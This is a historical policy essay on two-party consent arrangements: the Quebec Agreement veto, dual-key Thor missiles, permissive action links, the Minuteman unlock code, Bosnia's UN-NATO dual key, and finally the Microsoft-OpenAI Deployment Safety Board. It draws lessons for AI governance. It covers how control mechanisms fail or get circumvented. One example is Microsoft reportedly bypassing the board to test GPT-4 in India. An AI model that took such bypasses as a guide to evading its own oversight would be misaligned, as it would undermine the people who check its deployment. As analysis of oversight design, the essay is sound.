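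The Act ended technical cooperation but did not mention the British veto. On 12 May 1947 officials gave Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy an oral summary of the Quebec Agreement. They did not tell it about the 1945 memorandum that had downgraded consent to consultation. Two Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were especially disturbed and pressed to have the veto removed. Lovett later recalled, in a record published by the U.S. State Department, that ending the veto became a "salient objective" of the negotiations that followed.

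The administration also wanted uranium. Britain had about 3,200 tons of it, far more than it could use, while the American bomb programme was running short. At a meeting in November 1947, Lovett told the senators that he aimed to scrap the consent clause and move most of the British stockpile to the United States. Vandenberg was satisfied, according to Forrestal, but warned that he would propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain if Lovett failed. Congress was then considering the Marshall Plan, the programme to rebuild western Europe.

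Lovett told the Joint Committee that the British negotiators had arrived with instructions not to ship "a single pound" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948). Halfway through the talks they went home to consult ministers, and they returned ready to concede. On 7 January 1948 the two countries and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with a *modus vivendi*, an informal interim arrangement recorded as a minute of the Combined Policy Committee. Lovett's lawyers advised that this form did not need the Senate's approval. He assured the Joint Committee that "all embarrassing political provisions" were gone, including the one on consent to use the bomb.

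### Why the clause did not last

British dependence helps to explain why Churchill consented in 1945 and why Attlee's government gave way in 1947. Britain was already the weaker partner when it obtained the consent clause in 1943, but American needs later changed. In 1943 the Americans wanted some British scientists, and Roosevelt wanted good relations with Churchill. By 1947 the Americans wanted British uranium, and Britain needed American aid.

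The consent clause had limited force from the start because Britain had no physical means of enforcing it. Britain held no component or code that the Americans needed, so they could have used the bomb without British consent, though doing so would have damaged the alliance. Under the later Anglo-American missile arrangement, by contrast, a British officer had a key.

The lack of legislative backing best explains the timing. Two leaders had made the promise personally, and by the end of July 1945 Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office. Congress got rid of the clause within eight months of hearing about it. Roosevelt might never have obtained the clause if he had shown Congress the agreement in 1943, but keeping it secret left the promise with few defenders.

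Spy scandals did more to end information sharing than to end the veto. In 1946 the exposure of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union, made it politically impossible for American officials to share information with Britain. The more damaging case of Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist at Los Alamos, became public only in 1950, two years after the veto ended.

The start of the Cold War made the Americans less willing to accept a limit on the bomb. Lovett told the British that no Western country could feel secure if anything held back American bomb production. It also gave Britain more reason to want a veto, because Soviet forces could reach Britain more easily than they could reach the United States. But in November 1945, before the confrontation hardened, American and British officials had already agreed to weaken the requirement from consent to consultation.

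On a more favourable reading, the clause worked and Britain then traded it away. The United States asked for Britain's consent before using the bomb and waited for the answer. The *modus vivendi* also removed the President's power over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy and reopened exchanges in nine areas of research. Arneson adds that joint buying greatly increased the uranium available to both countries. Hymans credits joint control of uranium with sustaining the special relationship after the McMahon Act.

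This reading is right about the wartime period, although no disagreement ever tested the clause. The claim that Britain made a good trade is harder to defend. The United States took the whole output of the Belgian Congo's uranium mines for two years and most of Britain's unused stock, and Lovett told Congress that the terms on information seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". But Britain was giving up a veto it could not enforce and that American officials no longer regarded as binding in its original form.

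Neither public could judge the bargain, because the *modus vivendi* was also top secret. A Soviet agent had reported the terms of the Quebec Agreement to Moscow sixteen days after Churchill and Roosevelt signed it. In 1951 Churchill asked Truman for permission to publish the agreement, and Truman declined. Its terms became public in April 1954, when Churchill read them to the House of Commons.

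## Dual-key nuclear missiles and electronic locks in NATO

After 1948 Britain had no formal say over American nuclear weapons, even though American bombers able to carry them used British airfields. Attlee tried to regain some influence when he visited Washington in December 1950. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified American documents, Truman gave him a personal assurance about consultation but refused to put it in writing. In the public statement Truman agreed only to keep Britain "informed".

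In 1958 the United States agreed to supply Britain with 60 Thor missiles, which had a range of 1,500 miles and could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England. A launch needed two keys, one British and one American, so Britain could physically enforce a veto. The deployment, code-named Project Emily, lasted from 1959 to 1963.

### A key for each government

*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes the political pressure behind this arrangement. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the American government was in a hurry to base missiles in Europe. The Labour opposition complained that British ministers knew too little about American nuclear operations in Britain and had too little control over them. The British government asked for a paragraph that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles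 on American bases. A draft agreement in January 1958 set out a dual-key procedure.

The final text made a launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". The Americans insisted on a reference to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which commits members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Harold Macmillan, the Prime Minister, accepted the reference but had the wording changed to give more weight to the circumstances at the time. A closer tie to Article 5 would have made it harder for Britain to refuse a launch after an attack on another ally. Britain published the agreement, so Parliament and anti-nuclear protesters could argue about Britain's veto from the start, as they never could about the veto in the Quebec Agreement.

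Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. A launch order had to reach each squadron through two channels. One ran from the Air Ministry in London through the RAF's Bomber Command. The other ran from Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's long-range bombers and missiles, through an American air division in Britain. The British officer's key started the launch sequence, and the American officer's key armed the warhead.

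The two keys did not give equal protection. Only one American took part in each launch, so Twigge and Scott think it "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal. They are less sure that a British crew could not have armed its missiles without American consent, and say this was perhaps not impossible. In 1960 an RAF officer armed a Thor by accident when he leaned on the American keyway. Engineers from the manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another RAF launch officer recalled that devising ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than exploit them.

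### What the Thor force gave up for speed

The original plan was to keep the warheads away from the missiles until a crisis developed. If the warheads were at Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk, the force would need an estimated 57 hours to become operational. Storing them at the four main missile bases would cut this to 24 hours. With the warheads permanently fitted, the missiles could be ready in 15 minutes.

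The American senator Stuart Symington thought the slower options were inadequate and threatened to complain to Congress. The RAF also wanted the warheads fitted. British intelligence then estimated that the government might have only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, in which case missiles without warheads would be "largely valueless". The decision to fit them came in May 1960.

Fitting the warheads, rather than using two keys, saved the time. But once the warheads were on missiles operated by another country's air force, the American key was almost all that was left of American custody. This was a legal problem because the Pentagon had assured Congress that it would keep warheads separate from the vehicles that carried them. That month, US Secretary of State Christian Herter was warned that holding one of two firing keys could hardly count as exclusive custody. If it did, the ally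 with the other key could claim exclusive custody too.

While the warheads were stored separately, a government also had time to change its mind, because it could have stopped them on the road hours before anyone could turn a key. After May 1960 the sequence from order to launch took about 15 minutes. In that time the crew checked the equipment, raised the missile, fuelled it and switched it to internal power. The officers received authenticated codes and turned their keys only in the final phase.

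Crews could pause the countdown eight minutes from launch, or two minutes from launch with the missile fuelled. A missile could stay fuelled for no more than two hours before the liquid oxygen froze its components, and it then needed six hours to recover. These pauses let leaders prepare without committing themselves, but they also let one side bring the missiles close to launch without the other's key.

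### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 27 October, when war seemed closest, Macmillan told the head of the RAF that he wanted Bomber Command ready to act if necessary but did not want it alerted. Two hours later Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, who led Bomber Command, ordered a precautionary alert, which he had the authority to do without asking ministers. Fifty-nine of the 60 Thors were at 15 minutes' readiness.

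Twigge and Scott find no evidence that Cross exceeded his powers, and point out that about 65% of the force was normally at high readiness. But Cross apparently alerted the missiles without consulting the Americans. The American air division in Britain would have known, since its officers held the other keys, but historians have found no sign that senior people in Washington knew. Cross later said that nobody at Strategic Air Command answered his calls during the crisis.

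In *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Scott writes that we do not know what Prime Minister Macmillan understood about the force's readiness or its later actions. Scott also cites evidence that crews raised some Thors to the eight-minute hold, which Soviet observers near the bases could presumably have seen. The dual key prevented either country from launching a Thor alone, but it didn't stop one of them from taking a step that the Soviet Union might have mistaken for preparation to launch.

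The agreement left the launch decision to the two governments, but both had given commanders some authority in advance, a form of standing consent. Cross could attack the Soviet Union with British nuclear weapons under certain conditions. According to documents that Burr (2001) published, President Dwight Eisenhower had authorised American commanders in the 1950s to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies. It is uncertain whether the two sets of instructions together permitted a Thor launch. If they did, the two approvals might have come from officers who had lost contact with their governments. During the crisis, American officers wore their keys around their necks instead of locking them in a safe.

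Britain's veto covered the Thors but not an American decision to go to war, and it did not reduce the damage that opposing such a decision could do to relations with Washington. The United States had about 5,000 other warheads that could strike the Soviet Union. The British chiefs of staff expected Washington to tell them before it attacked Cuba, but thought this might mean "information rather than consultation". Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, advised against asking President John Kennedy for more time once he had decided to act. He thought the request would change nothing and would do lasting damage to relations, because Kennedy would conclude that Britain had wanted to "chicken out".

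Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors under United Nations supervision if the Soviet Union did the same with its missiles in Cuba, but Kennedy's advisers told him the time was not right. Kennedy instead secretly agreed to withdraw the Jupiters, similar American missiles based in Italy and Turkey. Britain had already decided to give up the Thors, mainly because they were expensive and would not survive a Soviet first strike.

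### "Token custody" at NATO bases

The Jupiters had already worried American legislators. NATO's supreme commander in Europe had 30 under his command in Italy and 15 in Turkey. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries. Chet Holifield, who led the group, reported to Kennedy on the committee's behalf that the system of American custody was "fictional" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). He drew attention to the Jupiter bases and to the danger of unauthorised use.

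Holifield told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the United States had custody in the technical sense the law required, but that at some sites it had in practice handed the weapons to its allies and kept "just a token custody". He feared espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments, and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which a local unit would seize the weapons. One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

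Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, travelled with the group. The National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* gives his later account of an airbase where German fighter-bombers stood ready with American nuclear bombs. The American half of the dual key there depended on the judgement of one young American sentry. Agnew asked him what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without authorisation. The sentry was unsure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

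Shared duties also made the two parties less distinct. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), an American survey of security at allied bases, found that allied personnel worked so closely with the armed aircraft and missiles that they helped enforce the two-person rule on the Americans. This may have made it harder for a single American to tamper with a weapon, but it was awkward because the Americans were there partly to keep their allies from controlling the weapons.

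### How a permissive action link works

Agnew suggested an electronic lock whose master control the United States would keep. The resulting device, a permissive action link, prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without entering a code. In the White House memorandum *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy ordered such devices for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them.

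His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out the technical options a week earlier. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Some older bombs would temporarily get a mechanical combination lock that covered the socket for the arming plug. Guards would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

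Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the last:

1. Stop a mentally disturbed individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

He thought existing safeguards already met the first aim at least partly, and that the new locks would certainly deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. The locks could not fully meet the fourth aim, because captors with enough time might bypass them. That would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

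The lock's value depended on who held the code. Wiesner explained that any level of command could hold it, including the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer had it, the weapon would be as ready for use as before, but an attacker might need to coerce only one person. If a distant headquarters held the code, German pilots could take off with a bomb and still be unable to detonate it. The United States would then no longer depend on its ally's promise, or on a sentry shooting accurately, to prevent unauthorised use. The value of a digital lock on AI hardware would also depend on who held the code.

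The locks strengthened only the American side of a dual key. The allies received no code, although they could still refuse to fly the aircraft or fire the missile. Where American forces had both the weapon and the aircraft, there was no second party, and the lock enforced the President's control over the American military. Sandia Lab News, the newspaper of the laboratory that developed the locks, describes them as a practical way to improve presidential control. The Thor missiles, which were outside NATO command, never had the locks.

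### Why commanders resisted

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee in September 1962 that the links could be useful in some places, but urged great caution in fitting them to weapons that only Americans could reach. He warned that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device introduced too quickly. Communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, he argued, and if an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops might have weapons they could not use.

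Holifield partly agreed. He had wanted locks for weapons on allied soil but thought that locks for weapons on American ships would cause needless delay. Committee members also worried about installing the devices everywhere before anyone had experience with them. Presidential advisers were reluctant to treat one ally differently from another, but Holifield replied that NATO had never been meant to treat all its members alike.

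Wiesner's memorandum contains a good answer to Lemnitzer's objection. If a unit may fire only when it receives an order, headquarters can send the code with the order, and the lock requires no additional message. The delay Lemnitzer feared would therefore matter most if commanders expected to use weapons without a fresh order, for instance under Eisenhower's advance authorisations. The lock would then block a use that the President had approved in general terms, unless someone had released the code beforehand. Wiesner noted that leaders could release the code in advance in an emergency, but this would remove the extra protection when the risk of unauthorised use was high.

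### The dispute over the Minuteman code

A lock also fails if the people it is meant to restrain know the code. The United States first deployed Minuteman missiles in 1962, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on fitting them with permissive links until a feasibility study was ready. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and founder of the disarmament group Global Zero, said the crews' unlock code was eight zeros until 1977.

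The House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether this was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the reply: "A code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, the military added that crews must unlock a missile and then, in a separate process, command it to launch, and that the launch centres do not store the codes.

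Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The version in force in 1973 states that the code switches "under normal conditions" will be set at 00000000, and shows a panel with that setting. The setting alone does not prove that crews would have launched with zeros, since they might have had to enter a different number first. But Blair points out that the launch checklist had no step for entering a code, and a crew member only turned a switch to "enable". The checklist in the March 1978 manual did include a step for inserting an unlock code.

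Blair's other evidence is a declassified Strategic Air Command history for 1977. The command wanted to save money by reducing the number of crews, and to let one officer sleep during a shift. That weakened the two-person rule, so the command needed another safeguard. According to the history, it had to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the unlock code, which would instead arrive with the launch order.

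The manuals and the history make Blair's account of the procedure more convincing. The military's reported reply describes later safeguards but does not explain why the command had to remove a code from the launch centres in 1977. The history does not give the old code, so the claim about zeros rests on the manuals and the memories of former crew members. But any code kept in the launch centre would have had the same weakness. Before 1977, the main protection against unauthorised launch was that several officers had to act together, and the code added little.

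### A second consent to the President's order

None of these locks restrains the President, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, professors at Columbia University, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that before the United States used nuclear weapons first, the Secretary of Defense should have to certify that the order was valid, and the Attorney General that it was legal.

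A bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would give the second approval to Congress. It would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. Markey and Lieu introduced the bill in 2016 and have reintroduced it several times, but Congress has not passed it.

Congress would be a more independent approver than the two cabinet members, because the President appoints them and can dismiss them. An official who refused might be out of office within the hour. The President would still have to find a replacement willing to sign, and the delay would give others a chance to object. But Congress would struggle to debate a strike without alerting the enemy. Some supporters of the bill might see that as an advantage, since it would make a surprise nuclear attack almost impossible.

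Critics object that there may be no time for a second approval. A missile launched from Russia can reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive sooner. Once officers have detected an attack and briefed the President, only minutes are left. General Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, said the military had in practice built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack" (quoted in Blair 2014). Another approver would face the same deadline and pressure, and might be impossible to reach.

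The usual reply is that this objection applies to retaliation, whereas both proposals concern first use. A president considering whether to start a nuclear war will usually have longer to decide. The Cuban missile crisis shows how much the extra time can matter, although Kennedy was deciding about conventional force. On 16 October he first thought military action was necessary, but by the time he spoke publicly six days later he had chosen a naval blockade. Scott thinks Kennedy might well have attacked if he had believed he had to decide on the first day.

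The reply is weaker when a warning of attack may be false, as several were during the Cold War. A president who launches in response to a false alarm believes the strike is retaliation, but it is first use. The 2017 version of Markey and Lieu's bill let the President determine whether an enemy had launched first, so a president who believed a false alarm would not have needed a second approval.

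## The United Nations and NATO in Bosnia: two keys for air strikes, 1993 to 1995

An air attack in Bosnia needed the approval of both NATO, which had the aircraft, and the United Nations, which had peacekeepers on the ground. They often had only hours to decide, whereas Britain and the United States never had to decide whether to turn their keys and launch a Thor missile. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a "safe area", after UN officers had turned down or delayed several requests for air support. The Serb forces then murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys.

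### Why there were two keys

The UN Protection Force (UNPROFOR) was in Bosnia mainly to help deliver aid during the war that began in April 1992. Its troops were lightly armed and needed Serb permission to cross the roughly 70% of the country that Serb forces held. From April 1993, NATO aircraft enforced a ban on military flights over Bosnia. General Rupert Smith, who worked on the ban as a staff officer in London and later commanded the UN troops in Bosnia, said that any staff college would throw out a student who proposed putting two forces with separate political masters in the same space. His account appears in *International Decision Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), the transcript of a conference in The Hague where many of those involved compared their memories with the documents.

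In June 1993 the Security Council promised to deter attacks on six safe areas. UN officials estimated that this would take 34,000 more troops, but the Council chose a "light option" of 7,600 and relied on the threat of air power to make up the difference, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), a report on the same conference. The Council's resolution called for "close coordination" between those flying the aircraft and the UN, but did not specify who would make the final decision.

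David Hannay, then British ambassador to the UN, told the conference that governments accepted the simple principle that the UN had to ask for a strike, and that they doubted NATO would respect the UN's mission if it acted alone. Jenonne Walker, who handled Bosnia policy at the White House, remembered more of a struggle. By her account, NATO agreed to require only consultation with the UN at a meeting that ended at 2 a.m. on 3 August 1993. The British ambassador to NATO then proposed a UN veto at a follow-up meeting on 9 August, while officials in Washington listened on an open line and shouted "No, no, no!" But the *New York Times* had reported on 8 August that American officials were prepared to let the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, approve the first strike, so the veto may have surprised fewer people in Washington than Walker recalls.

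### How a request travelled

The UN distinguished between two kinds of attack. Close air support defended UN troops by hitting the forces attacking them, while air strikes could hit other targets to put pressure on the enemy's leaders. Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's civilian representative in Zagreb, held the UN key for close air support. Boutros-Ghali controlled air strikes from New York, although Akashi authorised those of May 1995. The American admiral who commanded NATO's southern forces from Naples held the NATO key.

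A footnote in *International Decision Making in the Age of Genocide* describes the route for a request from Srebrenica. The request went from the battalion commander to a regional headquarters in Tuzla, then to UNPROFOR's Bosnian headquarters in Sarajevo, and then to Zagreb. There the Force Commander, the senior UN general in the former Yugoslavia, had to approve it before Akashi could. It went to Naples only after both had approved it. The UN key was therefore a series of approvals, and an officer at any level could stop a request without Akashi hearing of it.

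UNPROFOR first asked for close air support on 12 March 1994, when Serb guns were shelling French troops at Bihać. Authorisation took more than four hours, and by then the guns had gone. Akashi later admitted hesitating, partly because he suspected the departing Force Commander of using the request to challenge civilian authority. After the incident, he ordered a shorter procedure. Poor equipment caused other delays. Vere Hayes, who served at UNPROFOR's headquarters outside Sarajevo, recalled losing contact with the city, fourteen miles away, because the satellite link ran through a station in America that had flooded.

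### Goražde, April 1994

The two organisations had worked well together in February 1994, after a shell killed at least 58 people in a Sarajevo market. Boutros-Ghali asked NATO to threaten air strikes, and NATO gave the Serbs ten days to withdraw their heavy weapons from around the city. The Serbs moved most of the weapons in time, and NATO did not have to carry out the strikes.

The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999), an inquiry into the fall of Srebrenica, describes how Serb forces began an offensive against the safe area of Goražde on 31 March. General Michael Rose, then UNPROFOR's commander in Bosnia, was the first to hold back. He believed that peacekeepers could use only limited force, and that an attack on the government troops defending a safe area was not an attack on the area itself. He tried to arrange a ceasefire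 instead. UNPROFOR later concluded that the Serbs had used the talks as cover for their advance.

On 10 April Rose asked for close air support. American aircraft dropped three bombs on an artillery command post at 18:26, and the shelling stopped. It resumed the next day and stopped again after a second NATO attack. But the Bosnian Serb commander, General Ratko Mladić, threatened to retaliate against UN personnel, and on 14 April his forces took about 150 of them hostage.

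Two days later NATO refused to continue. UNPROFOR had asked a pilot to make several passes over a tank to confirm that the tank was attacking, and a Serb missile brought the aircraft down. The commander in Naples then said he would approve attacks only on strategic targets, and no longer on tactical ones such as single tanks. Rose had already said that strategic strikes would need a new mandate from the Security Council, so for a few days each organisation would approve only the kind of attack that the other had ruled out.

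NATO issued an ultimatum on 22 April, and Akashi reached an agreement with the Serb leaders in Belgrade the next day. The Serb forces stopped advancing but kept about 15% of what most people had considered the safe area. UNPROFOR officers concluded that the Serbs had advanced in steps, pausing each time to see whether NATO would attack.

### Pale, May 1995

Smith took over in Bosnia in 1995 and was more willing than Rose to use air power. When a mortar round killed eleven people near Sarajevo on 7 May and the shelling spread, he asked for air strikes, but Akashi refused. At a meeting in Paris five days later, Akashi stressed the drawbacks of using more force, and the new Force Commander, the French general Bernard Janvier, warned that it would lead to hostage-taking.

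Later that month Serb forces removed heavy weapons from collection points around Sarajevo that UN troops were guarding, and ignored an ultimatum from Smith. According to the United Nations inquiry, Akashi this time agreed to air strikes, authorising them at 16:20 on 25 May. Thirteen minutes later a NATO officer told him that six aircraft had hit two ammunition bunkers near Pale, the Bosnian Serb capital. Smith had picked the target because he wanted the Serb leaders to see and hear the explosions. Authorisation by two parties can be quick when both have made up their minds beforehand.

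The Serbs responded by shelling the safe areas, and one shell killed 71 people in Tuzla. After a second round of strikes on 26 May, the Serbs seized several hundred UN personnel. By that afternoon more than 400 were hostages or trapped in Serb territory. Their captors handcuffed some to likely targets and showed them on television.

Smith had expected hostage-taking. He told the Hague conference that he had telephoned the governments with troops at risk and they had told him to go ahead. He added, "Two bombings later, they were not ok." Peter Galbraith, then the American ambassador to Croatia, asked why the UN had not withdrawn its exposed people first. Smith replied that this would have meant abandoning the collection points, which the strikes were meant to restore, and that the Serbs could react faster than he could move his troops.

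On 28 May President Bill Clinton's senior advisers agreed to an unannounced pause in the bombing, after Clinton spoke by telephone with the leaders of Britain and France. Wim Kok, the Dutch prime minister, said that nobody told his government about the pause, although Dutch soldiers were in Srebrenica. On 29 May Janvier issued a directive that put the safety of UN personnel ahead of carrying out the UN's mandate.

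The Serbs released the last hostages in June. Hasan Muratović, a wartime Bosnian minister, believes that Janvier secured their release by promising not to call for more air strikes. Muratović says a European mediator confirmed this to him at a dinner in Vienna. However, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Janvier's notes of a meeting on 4 June and Mladić's diary suggest that Mladić demanded such a promise, but neither records Janvier making it. Mladić may not have needed the promise, since on 9 June Janvier told Akashi and Smith that the UN could no longer use air power because its soldiers were on the ground.

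### Srebrenica, 6 to 11 July 1995

By July about 300 Dutch soldiers were left in Srebrenica, half the original number, because the Serbs would not let men return from leave. When Serb forces attacked on 6 July, the Dutch commander, Colonel Thom Karremans, asked for close air support, and he asked again on 8 July. General Kees Nicolai, the chief of staff in Sarajevo, refused both times because he thought the requests did not meet Janvier's rules, which allowed air power only as a last resort. According to SENSE's coverage of Mladić's later trial, Nicolai testified that UN commanders were also reluctant because they feared the Serb reaction.

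Neither request reached Akashi, who held the UN key. On 8 July he was in Geneva with Boutros-Ghali, Janvier and Smith, who had interrupted his leave, and they did not discuss the attack. The next day an aide told Akashi, correctly, that UN headquarters in Zagreb had received no request for close air support, but this was only because the UN command in Sarajevo had stopped both requests.

That evening Janvier and Akashi ordered the Dutch to block the roads into the town with about 50 soldiers and six armoured vehicles. Nicolai told the Hague conference that the block was meant to ensure that a Serb attack on UN troops would satisfy the conditions for air support, and that nobody expected it to stop the Serb army. Karremans called it "an impossible mission". The UN command in Sarajevo sent UN headquarters in Zagreb an advance request for air support, with a list of targets, and UN officers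 warned the Serbs that an attack on the blocking position would bring in NATO aircraft.

Serb aims were growing at the same time. Orders of 2 July had been to reduce the enclave to its urban core. On 9 July, after meeting little resistance, the Serb leaders decided to take the town. The United Nations inquiry gives these times for what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July, about 18:30 | Serb infantry appeared above the town. Karremans asked for close air support, and Tuzla and Sarajevo approved. |
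| About 19:00 | Janvier learned that aircraft could be ready within an hour and could attack at night. |
| About 21:35 | Zagreb heard that the fighting had stopped. Janvier put off air support until morning. |
| 11 July, 06:00 | NATO aircraft were in the air. |
| 07:45 | The Dutch apparently sent a new request. |
| About 10:00 | A request reached Sarajevo. |
| About 11:00 | The Serbs resumed their attack, and the request reached Zagreb. |
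| 12:17 | Akashi approved. |
| 14:07 | Serb soldiers raised their flag in the town. |
| 14:40 | Two aircraft dropped two bombs. |

Nearly eighteen hours passed between the evening request and Akashi's approval. Janvier's stated reasons for waiting were that it was dark, that bombs might hit the wrong people, and that Dutch infantry were better placed to stop Serb infantry. A Serb general had also assured him that the offensive was over. Karremans gave Janvier some backing by reporting that the position could hold and that air support would not be useful just then, though he wanted it ready by 06:00.

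Nicolai finds these reasons unconvincing, because it was still light when he forwarded the request and Janvier himself had set the conditions that the Serb attack met. David Harland, who wrote the UN inquiry and interviewed Janvier for it, says Janvier told him he had not wanted to use air power even if the conditions were met. If so, darkness was not the main obstacle. Akashi says he was ready to approve throughout, and did so within about ten minutes once Janvier brought him the request.

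Confusion caused most of the delay the next morning. The Dutch were in their bunkers, expecting air strikes on forty targets to begin automatically, while staff in Zagreb were waiting to hear that the Serbs had attacked again. The new request may have stalled in Tuzla because an officer thought it was incomplete or on the wrong form, or because the fax line was down. None of this should have mattered, since Janvier and Akashi eventually signed the form sent from Sarajevo two days earlier. Meanwhile, the aircraft had to return to Italy to refuel and could not be back until about 14:00.

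After the two bombs fell, the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners, of whom there were about 30, and to shell the refugees. Joris Voorhoeve, the Dutch defence minister, telephoned Akashi to ask him to call off the aircraft, and Akashi did. Voorhoeve says that when Janvier's office had asked for his view a day or two earlier, he replied that the UN could not refuse air support. The inquiry recorded a weaker answer, that the Dutch would accept whatever Janvier decided. In both accounts, the Dutch government did not block air support on 10 July, but it asked for it to stop the next day, when the threat to its soldiers became immediate.

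The inquiry found that UN officers turned down at least three requests, and possibly five, before the town fell. It records no refusal by NATO.

### Pressure on the more exposed party

An attack could go ahead only if both organisations thought it worth the risk, and they risked very different things. NATO risked aircraft and their crews. The UN risked hundreds of soldiers and observers within Serb reach, as well as the aid convoys that the Serbs could block. Mladić therefore needed to make bombing too dangerous only for the UN, which he could do by taking hostages. In the Quebec Agreement and the Thor force, the weaker party had to worry about what refusing would do to its alliance, whereas in Bosnia an adversary who belonged to neither organisation made it more dangerous to consent.

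The pressure spread to NATO because Britain, France and the Netherlands were members and had troops in UNPROFOR, while the United States had no troops there. James Rubin, who advised the American ambassador to the UN, told the Hague conference that Washington could not insist on bombing over British and French objections when the troops in danger were theirs.

At Srebrenica, delay allowed harm, because the aircraft stayed away and the Serb advance continued while the UN did not answer. This is an important limit on the comparison with AI, since a delay by a developer's second approver keeps the system out of use and may prevent harm. The parallel is closer for an AI system that people urgently need for defence. The pressure on the UN is relevant in either case, because outsiders who want a particular answer can concentrate on whichever approver has more to lose.

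### From London to Operation Deliberate Force

On 21 July, ten days after Srebrenica fell, the United States and the countries with troops in Bosnia met in London and agreed that civilians should no longer hold the UN key. On 25 July Boutros-Ghali handed his authority over air strikes to General Janvier. This shortened the approval process, but an attack still needed the consent of both the UN and NATO. Janvier had himself put off air support on 10 July, so the transfer alone can't explain what happened next.

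The UN had also become less vulnerable to reprisals. Smith had begun withdrawing people from exposed positions at the end of May, without orders. He told the Hague conference that he did not know whether the UN would fight or leave, but that either way he had to get potential hostages out of reach. A new rapid reaction force gave UNPROFOR heavier weapons around Sarajevo.

On 28 August another shell hit the Sarajevo market. Smith made sure the last British troops left Goražde that night and then, in Janvier's absence, turned the UN key himself. NATO began Operation Deliberate Force on 30 August. The bombing continued, with a pause, until mid-September, while Croatian and Bosnian government troops advanced on the ground. The Serbs lifted the siege of Sarajevo that month, and the warring parties reached a peace agreement in November. The ground offensive makes it hard to say how much the bombing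 achieved by itself.

Many of those involved blame the dual key for the earlier failures. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports that participants in The Hague agreed it had hampered an effective response, and cites a 1996 Naval War College study by Brian Gawne subtitled "Paralyzed by Design". Voorhoeve thinks that effective deterrence before July 1995 would have saved 8,000 lives. Milan Gvero, one of Mladić's generals, gave this view some support when he told the Bosnian Serb assembly that they had decided to take Srebrenica once they judged that the outside world would not react immediately. An early air attack might have changed that judgement, although the hills made targets hard to find and Karremans himself had doubts about using air support on 9 July.

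Others think the dual key reflected an existing disagreement. Shashi Tharoor, who ran the UN's Balkan peacekeeping desk, said that governments wanted both a peacekeeping force and the appearance of military strength, and would not choose between them. Carl Bildt, the European peace negotiator, pointed out that Sarajevo and the eastern enclaves depended on supplies by road. Without Serb consent, he said, delivering them would have required a major combat operation. Removing the UN key would not have changed this.

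The evidence supports each side for a different period. A single NATO key would probably not have prevented the bombing pause that began in May, because the governments that wanted it were leading members of NATO. But on the evening of 10 July, aircraft were available and the Dutch government had not objected. If Karremans had needed only NATO's approval, he might have had air support that night.

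## The Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI, which began joint safety reviews of AI models in 2021, both stood to gain from the same launches, whereas the UN and NATO had different things to lose from an air strike in Bosnia. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, provided the computers on which OpenAI developed its models, and built those models into its own products. Their Deployment Safety Board brought together a model's developer and a company that used it. In 2022 Microsoft reportedly bypassed the board when it tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing search users in India.

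### What the board reviewed

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement for the British government's AI safety summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, which Microsoft did not specify. When a model reached one, the board reviewed it before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably includes putting it into a product such as Bing. This wording does not clearly cover OpenAI's internal use of an unreleased model.

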